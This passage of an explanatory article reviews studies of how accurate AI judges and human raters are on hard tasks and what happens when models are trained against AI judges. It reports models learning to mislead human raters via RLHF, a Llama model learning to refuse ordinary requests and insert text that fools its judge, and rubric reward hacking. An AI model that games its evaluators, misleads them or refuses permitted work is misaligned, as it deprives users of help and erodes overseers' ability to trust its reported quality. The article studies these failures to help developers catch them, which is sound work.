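The judges' instructions encouraged this behaviour by making full marks the default when the judge couldn't see the expected plan. When Verma and colleagues made half marks the default instead, the average score on hard requests across the five models rose from 78.6% to 80.9%, as high as when the judges could see the expected plan. Most of the gain came from the plans of the two smallest models, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The ceiling on the score was therefore at least partly a result of the instructions, as the researchers acknowledge for these two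 models.

### High agreement from judges that rarely object

The usual correction for this problem is a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It takes the agreement between two judges, subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance given how often each uses each mark, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person accepts 90 of 100 answers and an AI judge accepts all 100, they agree on 90%. That is also the agreement expected by chance when the judge accepts everything, so kappa is 0. If the judge instead accepts 90 answers, including 85 that the person accepted, they still agree on 90%, but the agreement expected by chance falls to 82%, so kappa is 0.44.

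The judges tested by Verma and colleagues gave identical marks 92.6% of the time without the expected plan and 79.1% of the time with it. Their average kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.56 without the plan and 0.42 with it. The figures without the plan imply that the judges would have agreed on roughly 83% of marks by chance, so the raw agreement rate overstates their consensus. Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures whether the judges are right.

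Correlation can be misleading too. Suppose an easy prompt has two answers with true qualities of 8 and 9, and a hard prompt has two with qualities of 3 and 4. An AI judge scores the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 4 and 3. Across all four answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with true quality, yet for each prompt it scores the worse answer higher. The correlation is high only because the judge correctly scores the answers to the easy prompt above the answers to the hard one.

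A judge's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones helps in estimating a model's average quality, but not in picking the best of several answers to one prompt. That requires ranking the answers correctly, as does the common training algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. A developer should test a judge for either use on answers to the same prompt, as *JudgeBench* does.

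### Proofs checked step by step

A reference answer helps an AI judge much less when the task is to write a proof. Ballon and colleagues set aside 115 proof problems because the reference answer was typically a short remark such as "Yes, proven". In one case GPT-5 correctly stated that the claim was true and gave a proof, but the judge marked the response wrong because the final answer didn't match the reference.

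*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this kind of work without such shortcuts. Leading models answered open-ended problems from very recent mathematical olympiads, and people then spent more than 500 hours marking every step of the answers as right or wrong. At the $90 an hour that companies typically advertise for mathematics roles, the marking alone would cost over $45,000.

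A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier one. If the third step of a proof is wrong, a tenth step that relies on it also counts as wrong, even if it follows from the ninth. A judge that compares each step only with the one before it would miss this. The judge also has to find errors made by very capable models, and these can be subtle.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 AI judges, some that marked every step and others that could also look for the first error. A few open models did well, but the rest did worse than closed ones. Open models are often the cheapest judges, so a developer may have to pay more to check proofs than to judge summaries.

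### Research proposals, where experts disagree

On tasks that are hard to define, a test can only measure agreement with experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement on AI safety research proposals. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

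At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% on judgements that the first researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. (A more direct estimate gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs.)

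Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI judges, agreed with the verdicts 60% of the time. The others scored within the range expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance even though both were among the best models at practical tasks.

Even the 60% score may be partly due to luck. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and Baig and colleagues tried 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the expected top score would be about 60%. This comparison is rough because the models don't err independently and each score averages several versions of the test. There is also some evidence of real skill, since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

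The judges scored low partly because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The researchers had been instructed not to do this, and Baig and colleagues gave the judges the same instructions. This focus appeared to drive 42% of the models' predictions when two proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Removing the question from the judge's prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time, not far below the human estimate.

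The conditions may also have been too limited for a fair test. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Someone deciding whether to spend months on a project would normally look up earlier work first.

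Models can do much better at research when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and let them run experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). It could learn from the result of each experiment, which a judge reading a proposal cannot do. The comparison doesn't test judging, but it suggests that a model that agrees poorly with experts about proposals is not necessarily poor at research in general.

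### What improves a judge

Developers can try to improve a judge by changing its instructions, giving it more time or training it further. Each method has raised accuracy in some tests and done little in others.

| Change | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini reasons for longer | Tan and colleagues | 71% | 81% |
| Fable 5 reasons for longer | Baig and colleagues | 48% | 60% |
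| QwQ-32B reasons first (hard requests, no expected plan) | Verma and colleagues | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o gets a more detailed prompt and writes its own answer first | Tan and colleagues | 51% | 57% |
| Fable 5 gets the human rubric | Baig and colleagues | 46% | 60% |
| Six judges instead of the best one (hard requests, no expected plan) | Verma and colleagues | 79.8% | 79.5% |

Reasoning helps when the judge can use it to work out the right answer. On the exam and contest questions, a judge that reasons for longer can often solve the problem and pick the answer that matches. On the agents' plans, the expected order may be only one of several that work, and the judge can't work out through reasoning which one the researchers chose. More reasoning didn't reliably help in the research proposal test either, where only Fable 5 improved with it in both formats.

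Rubrics also help unevenly. They list the qualities that count, but the judge still has to recognise them. Verma and colleagues found that asking for a separate mark on each criterion, instead of a free-form assessment, improved one judge's scores by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another judge and another model's plans, scores rose by 3.9 points on easy requests and fell by 0.8 on hard ones.

Examples of human verdicts can lower an AI judge's score. In a separate comparison, Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences to the rubric. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked, rather than to learn what makes a proposal good.

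Reference answers often help a great deal, but only if they are correct and the judge uses them well. In the olympiad test, 11 of the 100 disagreements that the mathematicians examined involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are others, such as m = 9 and n = 2, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had instructions to trust the reference.

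A judge can also rely too much on the reference. Across all difficulty levels in the agent test, seeing the expected plan lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. In one case, a plan used a tool that needed a forecast nobody had calculated. Gemini detected the missing forecast when it saw only that plan, but gave it full marks for order when it also saw the expected plan.

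Verma and colleagues then gave two judges an expected plan from a different task. On hard requests, Gemini scored 78.9% with either the wrong plan or the right one, and 84.6% with no plan. QwQ-32B largely ignored the wrong plan. The exact figures are uncertain, because the main results put Gemini's score with the right plan at 82.2% in the same setting. A developer can still use this kind of swap to check whether a judge is using its reference plan.

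Adding more judges didn't help in the agent test because they made the same mistakes. As the table shows, the six together were no better than GPT-5.4, the best single judge on average. A mixed panel may help more when its members have different weaknesses, but the developer has to test for this and can't assume it just because different companies made the models.

Further training can make a small model a much better judge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% in *JudgeBench*, while a version that the company Skywork had trained to compare answers scored 53%. A reward model built on the same base scored 62%, nearly as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. But most of the other models trained as judges scored below 41%, and Tan and colleagues suggest that these judges' training data contained too few difficult examples.

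Training for one kind of judging may not carry over to another. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, scored about 60% on hard requests in the agent test when it wasn't given the expected plan. It would have scored higher for each of the five models by giving every plan full marks.

Where experts set the standard, training on their labels may be the most promising approach. In *TIGER*, a reward model trained on one researcher's ratings of research ideas predicted that researcher's choices 77% of the time and a second researcher's 75% of the time. Reward models trained on AI ratings predicted the two researchers' choices 46% to 67% of the time. Only the models trained on AI ratings received literature reviews, which may explain part of the gap. Each researcher gave 2,000 ratings, which would take more than 330 hours at ten minutes per idea.

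## How accurate human raters are on hard tasks

An AI judge that gets a quarter of hard items wrong may still be the better choice if the people a developer can hire get a third wrong. Those people could be crowdworkers who spend a few minutes on each item, experts who spend hours, or experts with an AI assistant. AI judges compare well with hurried raters, but experts with enough time often do better, and AI help can improve their judgements further.

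### Three minutes to judge an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge answers when time is short, and whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to see. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. Each had three minutes to skim a passage of about 5,000 tokens, read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about it, and decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it.

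The researchers already knew the right answers because other readers had studied the passages without a time limit, and each programming problem came with a full set of tests.

| Task | Raters' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
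| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, the raters' judgments after training were less accurate than coin flips would have been. For the programs, the earlier formula for random errors suggests that replacing one accurate label would have taken about seven of the raters' labels before training and about 135 afterwards.

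The raters kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. But they mostly tested programs with a few simple inputs, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed those tests. The trained model's code was also more tangled and harder to read.

The raters also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement overstated their accuracy. Their verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with one another. If their errors had been independent, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.79 with the truth, but the actual correlation was 0.49.

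The models in this experiment were small and are now old, and the programming reward only imitated human raters by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. The imperfect reward therefore caused the problem, and an AI judge that consistently misses certain errors could cause it too.

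More recent studies show that better-qualified people also overlook errors, although they don't test whether training makes this worse. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Most of their disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. Teaching assistants often disagreed for the same reason in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026). In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, some graders made the opposite mistake and rejected a solution because they didn't know that a result it cited existed.

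### Fifty minutes to find a planted bug

OpenAI's CriticGPT study gave people more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and told them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Reviewers from the same pool, which OpenAI also used to train ChatGPT, then looked for problems in the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically took about fifty minutes per review.

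Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, even though the contractors who planted them had looked for bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed. The reviewers wrote shorter critiques and sometimes didn't know the software library used in the code. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could outperform the models, but consider these reviewers typical of the experienced contractors who supplied OpenAI's training data.

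Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Contractors preferred these assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs. The assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

AI help made no significant difference on harder code. In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, and they couldn't run either one. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The AI critic also had trouble finding the bugs, which limited how much it could help.

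The study also suggests that many ordinary human labels are too generous. CriticGPT checked answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison favours CriticGPT because raters used its critiques only on answers it had flagged.

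OpenAI has since replaced this approach with a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run the code. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to accuracy, since programmers can ignore correct comments and the figure excludes bugs the reviewer misses.

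Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that their coding model is learning to get mistakes past the reviewer, the problem that Wen's group found. The reviewer's comments led to changes 46% of the time on code the model had written by itself and 53% of the time on human code. They take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on the model's code. They also tested the reviewer on known bugs, but people had found all of those first. If the reviewer reports something people missed, somebody still has to check whether it is right.

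### Experts who take an hour or more

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI project, tests models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and would cost $86 at typical wages for the occupation.

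Two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. That is slightly below the 73–77% that Lee and colleagues estimated for short summaries. An AI grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

The errors made by the experts and the grader were partly systematic. The grader agreed less with experts about work from strong OpenAI models, and models are known to favour their own answers. If all the errors had been independent, these figures would mean that an expert is right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%. Fewer than two AI labels would then replace one expert label, so an AI label would be better value at any price below about $49.

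The experts also agreed with each other less when judging stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. When other experts re-rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. Human feedback may therefore become less reliable as models improve, even if the experts remain just as skilled.

In medicine, much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which physicians marked whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all marks were "met", much of the physicians' agreement could be due to chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, comes to just under 0.4.

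Two projects compared AI graders with these physicians using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". *MeditronFO* (2026) used the full set, and the open model Gemma-4-31B scored slightly higher than the physicians did against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, used 52 of the English cases, and its AI graders scored lower than the physicians. The result can depend on which cases and grader a developer chooses.

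The kind of criterion matters even more. *MKA* (2026) grades professional tasks with factual checks, such as whether a calculated value is correct, and both people and AI agree on almost all of them. By contrast, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had experts write their own marking schemes for business cases, and fewer than half of their scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

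| Material | Measure | Expert and expert | AI and expert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | Agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Factual checks | Agreement | 99.8% | 96.2% | *MKA* |
| Business cases | Scores within 10 points | 46.7% | 40% | *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* |
| Medical answers, full set | F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 | *MeditronFO* |
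| Medical answers, 52 cases | F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Competition proofs | Agreement | 90.4% | 90.8% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| Students' proofs | Agreement | 86.7% | 67.3% | *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* |

The results for proofs vary widely. GPT-5 matched the olympiad judges when the task was only to say whether a proof was correct. Partial credit is harder to judge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions and had two experts mark each one out of 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76, higher than any of the 20 AI models achieved.

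Graders of research-level proofs disagree even on a coarse scale. In *IMProofBench*, they gave identical marks on a four-point scale 56.2% of the time. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong.

Two studies of undergraduate proofs reached opposite conclusions about how well AI grading agrees with human grading. In one, teaching assistants agreed with each other much more often than with the AI, which often found real mistakes but penalized them more harshly. It also required steps that the course allowed students to skip. In the other, *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), the best AI graders matched the human marks as well as two people matched each other, or slightly better.

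The second study compared the people with each other but compared the AI with marks that the people had discussed and corrected, which favours the AI. Two independent graders who are each right 82% of the time agree with each other only 70% of the time. An equally accurate AI would agree with perfect marks 82% of the time, so it would appear 12 points better than the people.

Matching experts' average marks is also easier than matching their marks on each proof. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an AI grader's average marks for 14 models on advanced problems had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages. The researchers still recommend that people verify individual marks.

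### Whom would the AI judge replace?

A rough estimate put the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 grader on professional work at 74%. The students who judged programs in ten minutes were right 69% of the time before the model's training and 54% afterwards. Replacing human raters with an AI judge that is right 74% of the time would improve accuracy if the raters were those students, but reduce it if they were professionals who are right 82% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the tasks are different.

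The comparison in the CriticGPT study also depends on whether the human reviewers have CriticGPT's help. A developer who compared CriticGPT only with unaided reviewers might stop paying for human review. But reviewers using CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, so a developer who tested them too might keep human review if that improvement were worth the cost of a programmer's time.

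AI help also makes human accuracy harder to measure. After the first several hundred proofs, the olympiad judges could see a list of possible errors in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, with no overall verdict. They said the list made them faster and more accurate. The 90.4% agreement therefore partly reflects this help, and matching it is a greater achievement for GPT-5 than matching unaided experts would be.

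Shared help could also cause people and AI to overlook the same errors. Dekoninck and colleagues checked this by comparing the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's before and after the lists were introduced, and found no significant change in agreement.

The relevant comparison is between AI feedback and the human feedback a developer would otherwise buy. For a very large set of difficult questions, that may come from crowdworkers with a few minutes per question, who Tan and colleagues argue can't judge such answers reliably. For a few hundred legal documents, it may come from lawyers with AI tools. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, annotators with search engines and AI assistants were much more useful than unaided ones, so beating the unaided annotators would not have shown that AI could replace the aided ones.

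### Paying for care that the buyer can't see

On a hard task, a rater may take an hour to read carefully or a second to guess, and both produce the same kind of label. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could reward accuracy. They paid $3 for each correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for each wrong one. Someone buying training labels usually can't do this because they don't know the answers.

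In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of contract design. In their model, an annotator either considers a pair of answers carefully or picks one at random, and the buyer sees only the choice. Buyers commonly have an expert check a sample of the labels, but this works poorly for preferences because a careful annotator may have good reasons to disagree with the expert.

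Suppose that for every pair of answers, 70% of careful people prefer one and 30% prefer the other. A careful annotator would agree with a careful expert 58% of the time, and an annotator who guessed would agree 50% of the time. Telling the two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take more than 400 checks against the expert's choices.

Liu and colleagues instead propose checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier choices. If a careful annotator makes the same choice 90% of the time, 13 repeated pairs would be enough. But an annotator who always chose the longer answer would also pass easily.

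When a task has a correct answer that is hard to check, expert checks are more informative but very expensive. Checking 13 of one person's judgements would cost $4,680, using the earlier estimate of $360 for each long technical report.

The form of payment also matters. Liu and colleagues compare simple contracts with an ideal one in which the buyer can see the annotator's effort. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the buyer's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. With an all-or-nothing bonus, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). A hundred times as many checks would reduce the loss a hundredfold under the first contract, but little more than tenfold under the second.

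Better incentives don't make raters accurate if they lack the skill or time a task requires. The raters in Wen's study had a financial incentive to be accurate and tried hard, but they still accepted many wrong answers. An AI judge wouldn't need incentives, but the buyer would still have no correct answers to check its labels against.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement between raters reflects differences in their values, and using a single AI judge can hide it. Suppose 60% of physicians prefer a cautious answer that sends a patient to hospital, while 40% prefer one that suggests waiting. A reward model trained on many of their labels would learn to score the cautious answer 0.41 points higher, by the formula in the first section. If an AI judge preferred the cautious answer with 99% confidence, the gap would be 4.6 points, and training would favour caution much more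 strongly.

The AI judge would also look better than the physicians on a test of agreement. Two physicians chosen at random would agree 52% of the time, but a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with 60% of them. In another medical study, a panel of AI judges was slightly more consistent than clinicians, but Borgohain and Mariathas think this probably does not reflect better judgement.

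In an analysis of HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. This gives little support to the idea that real medical uncertainty causes most of the disagreement. Consistent differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks.

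But most of the disagreement remains unexplained, and some of it may be random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't separate this kind of inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion.

Disagreement among raters can be useful even when it doesn't reflect different values. If physicians disagree because a conversation leaves out the patient's age, a developer can add the age or train the model to ask for it. If an AI judge gives one confident answer instead, the developer may not notice that information is missing.

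To learn from disagreement between raters, a developer needs several people to label the same items and must keep each person's answer. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have marks from only two physicians. When those two disagree, nobody can tell whether one made a mistake or holds a view that many others share.

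## What happens when models are trained against AI judges on hard tasks

Most accuracy figures for AI judges come from tests on a fixed set of answers. Training demands more of a judge, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. On hard tasks, training against AI judges has produced proofs at the level of an olympiad gold medal, but also useless answers that leading AI judges rated near the top. In most successful runs, the judge had information that the model couldn't influence, such as expert scores or reference answers.

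### Small judges in place of a large one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of judge in the same training set-up. They used a broad mix of user requests and assumed that no program could check the answers. Having people measure quality throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a large model's scores as the standard. This "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9.

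The researchers then used the gold judge's scores on about 164,000 answers to train much smaller judges, versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers used these small judges to train three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. In this setup, the small judge plays the role of an ordinary AI judge and the gold judge that of a human expert, so a gap between their scores shows that the assistant is exploiting the small judge.

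All the judges in the table agreed well with the gold judge on a fixed test. The score corrects for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Trained model's final score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons without having imitated the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
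| 4B, reasons like the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons like the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

Almost every assistant eventually received near-perfect scores from the judge that trained it. When the training judge scored immediately, the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Training against the 4B reasoning judge led to much higher gold scores than training against the 14B judge, even though the 4B judge had agreed with the gold judge slightly less often on the fixed test. That test used answers from the same source as the judges' training data, so it couldn't measure how a judge would handle the unusual answers that a model produces late in training.

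Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring were exploited more severely than judges that wrote 200, and judges that wrote almost 1,000 gave the best results. But running a reasoning judge takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each assistant and another 32 to run the judge, for up to 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them singly, because eight answers to one prompt form 28 pairs.

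### High scores for useless answers

The gold judge's scores for the assistants trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. When the researchers read the Llama model's answers, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge about what the user wanted and how good the answer was, rather than to be a better assistant. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter it, but the judge still didn't detect the problem.

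The same answers also misled a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a set of prompts on which GPT-4.1 compares models, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the section with difficult prompts, but a version trained on pairwise comparisons scored 86.2% there, almost the same as o3. The other two assistants did worse on this test.

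Reasoning therefore made the small judges agree more closely with the gold judge, whose judgments still didn't match what users want. Even noisy human labels would have been better here, because any reader would have noticed immediately that the requested essay was missing.

The judges in this experiment are now old, and current ones may detect the pattern. But an 8-billion-parameter model misled much stronger judges, so a generally capable judge can still be misled. The result also casts doubt on other training gains measured only by AI judges. For example, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports clear gains from giving the judge reference answers during training, with Qwen2.5 7B scoring 74.1% on Arena-Hard. Reference answers are a sensible safeguard, but this score alone can't show that people would prefer the trained model.

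### Rubrics for medicine and science

Rubrics break a hard judgement into smaller ones, which should make judging easier. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually from a reference answer. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the rubrics to score answers from Qwen2.5 7B during training.

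In one experiment, researchers trained models on about 3,500 health conversations from HealthBench and tested them on another 1,000. The table shows how the result depended on the information the judge had.

| What the judge received with each answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
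| An AI rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

AI rubrics based on reference answers did as well as human rubrics, but AI rubrics written without them were clearly worse. At the earlier estimate of $45 for half an hour of an expert's time, human rubrics for 3,500 prompts would cost $157,500, so AI rubrics save a lot of money if the reference answers already exist. A model trained to imitate the expert answers scored only 20.4%, so training with feedback worked better than imitation in this case.

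However, GPT-4o-mini judged answers both during training and on HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit this particular judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, avoids this problem because its correct answers are known. There, the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher than training on the judge's overall scores, compared with 31% higher on HealthBench (both figures are relative gains).

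A later Scale AI project shows how much the choice of judge matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as judge. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions. Among the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, the researchers measured the share that all three models rejected.

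| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the model's apparent new progress was not real. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked criteria as met about two to four times as often as gpt-oss-120b. During training, it gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that training widened the gap between the judges.

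Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. A criterion might require a drug and its dose, for example, and the judge would give credit for the drug alone. Splitting such criteria would remove some of these errors.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The three leading models compared a model's answers from before and after medical training that used gpt-oss-120b. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

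The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could be wrong or too long. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a rubric with more penalties, so they can't say how much of the decline it would prevent. Their evidence comes from AI judges, although these agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

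Human experts gave a more favourable verdict on rubric training for research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about five points. This is one of the few successes on a task that is hard to define. The gain on the rubrics themselves was smaller, with experts judging that the plans met 79.8% of the criteria after training and 73.8% before. The researchers also suspect that their 30-billion-parameter judge couldn't properly reward plans for being cost-efficient. The experts judged only the plans, not the results of carrying them out, so a persuasive plan could still have failed in practice.

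Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a project that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. Training with both worked better than training with either alone.

### How DeepSeek trained a proof checker

Written proofs are hard to check, and a correct final answer doesn't make the reasoning sound. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a judge for this task alongside the model that writes the proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the process, which began with human labels:

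1. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate solutions.
2. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a proof with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw 0.
3. A proof checker learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a score. The closer its score was to the mathematicians' score, the higher its reward.
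4. The checker could still earn full reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. Mathematicians therefore scored a set of its written analyses too, and a second model learned from these scores to check whether the reported problems were real.
5. The researchers trained the checker again, this time multiplying its reward by the second model's score. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model, and its proof scores stayed equally accurate.
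6. The proof-writing model then trained with the checker's scores as its reward.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof received 0.24 if the writer described the flaw accurately and 0 if it called the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received 1. The best strategy was therefore to find and fix errors before submitting the proof.

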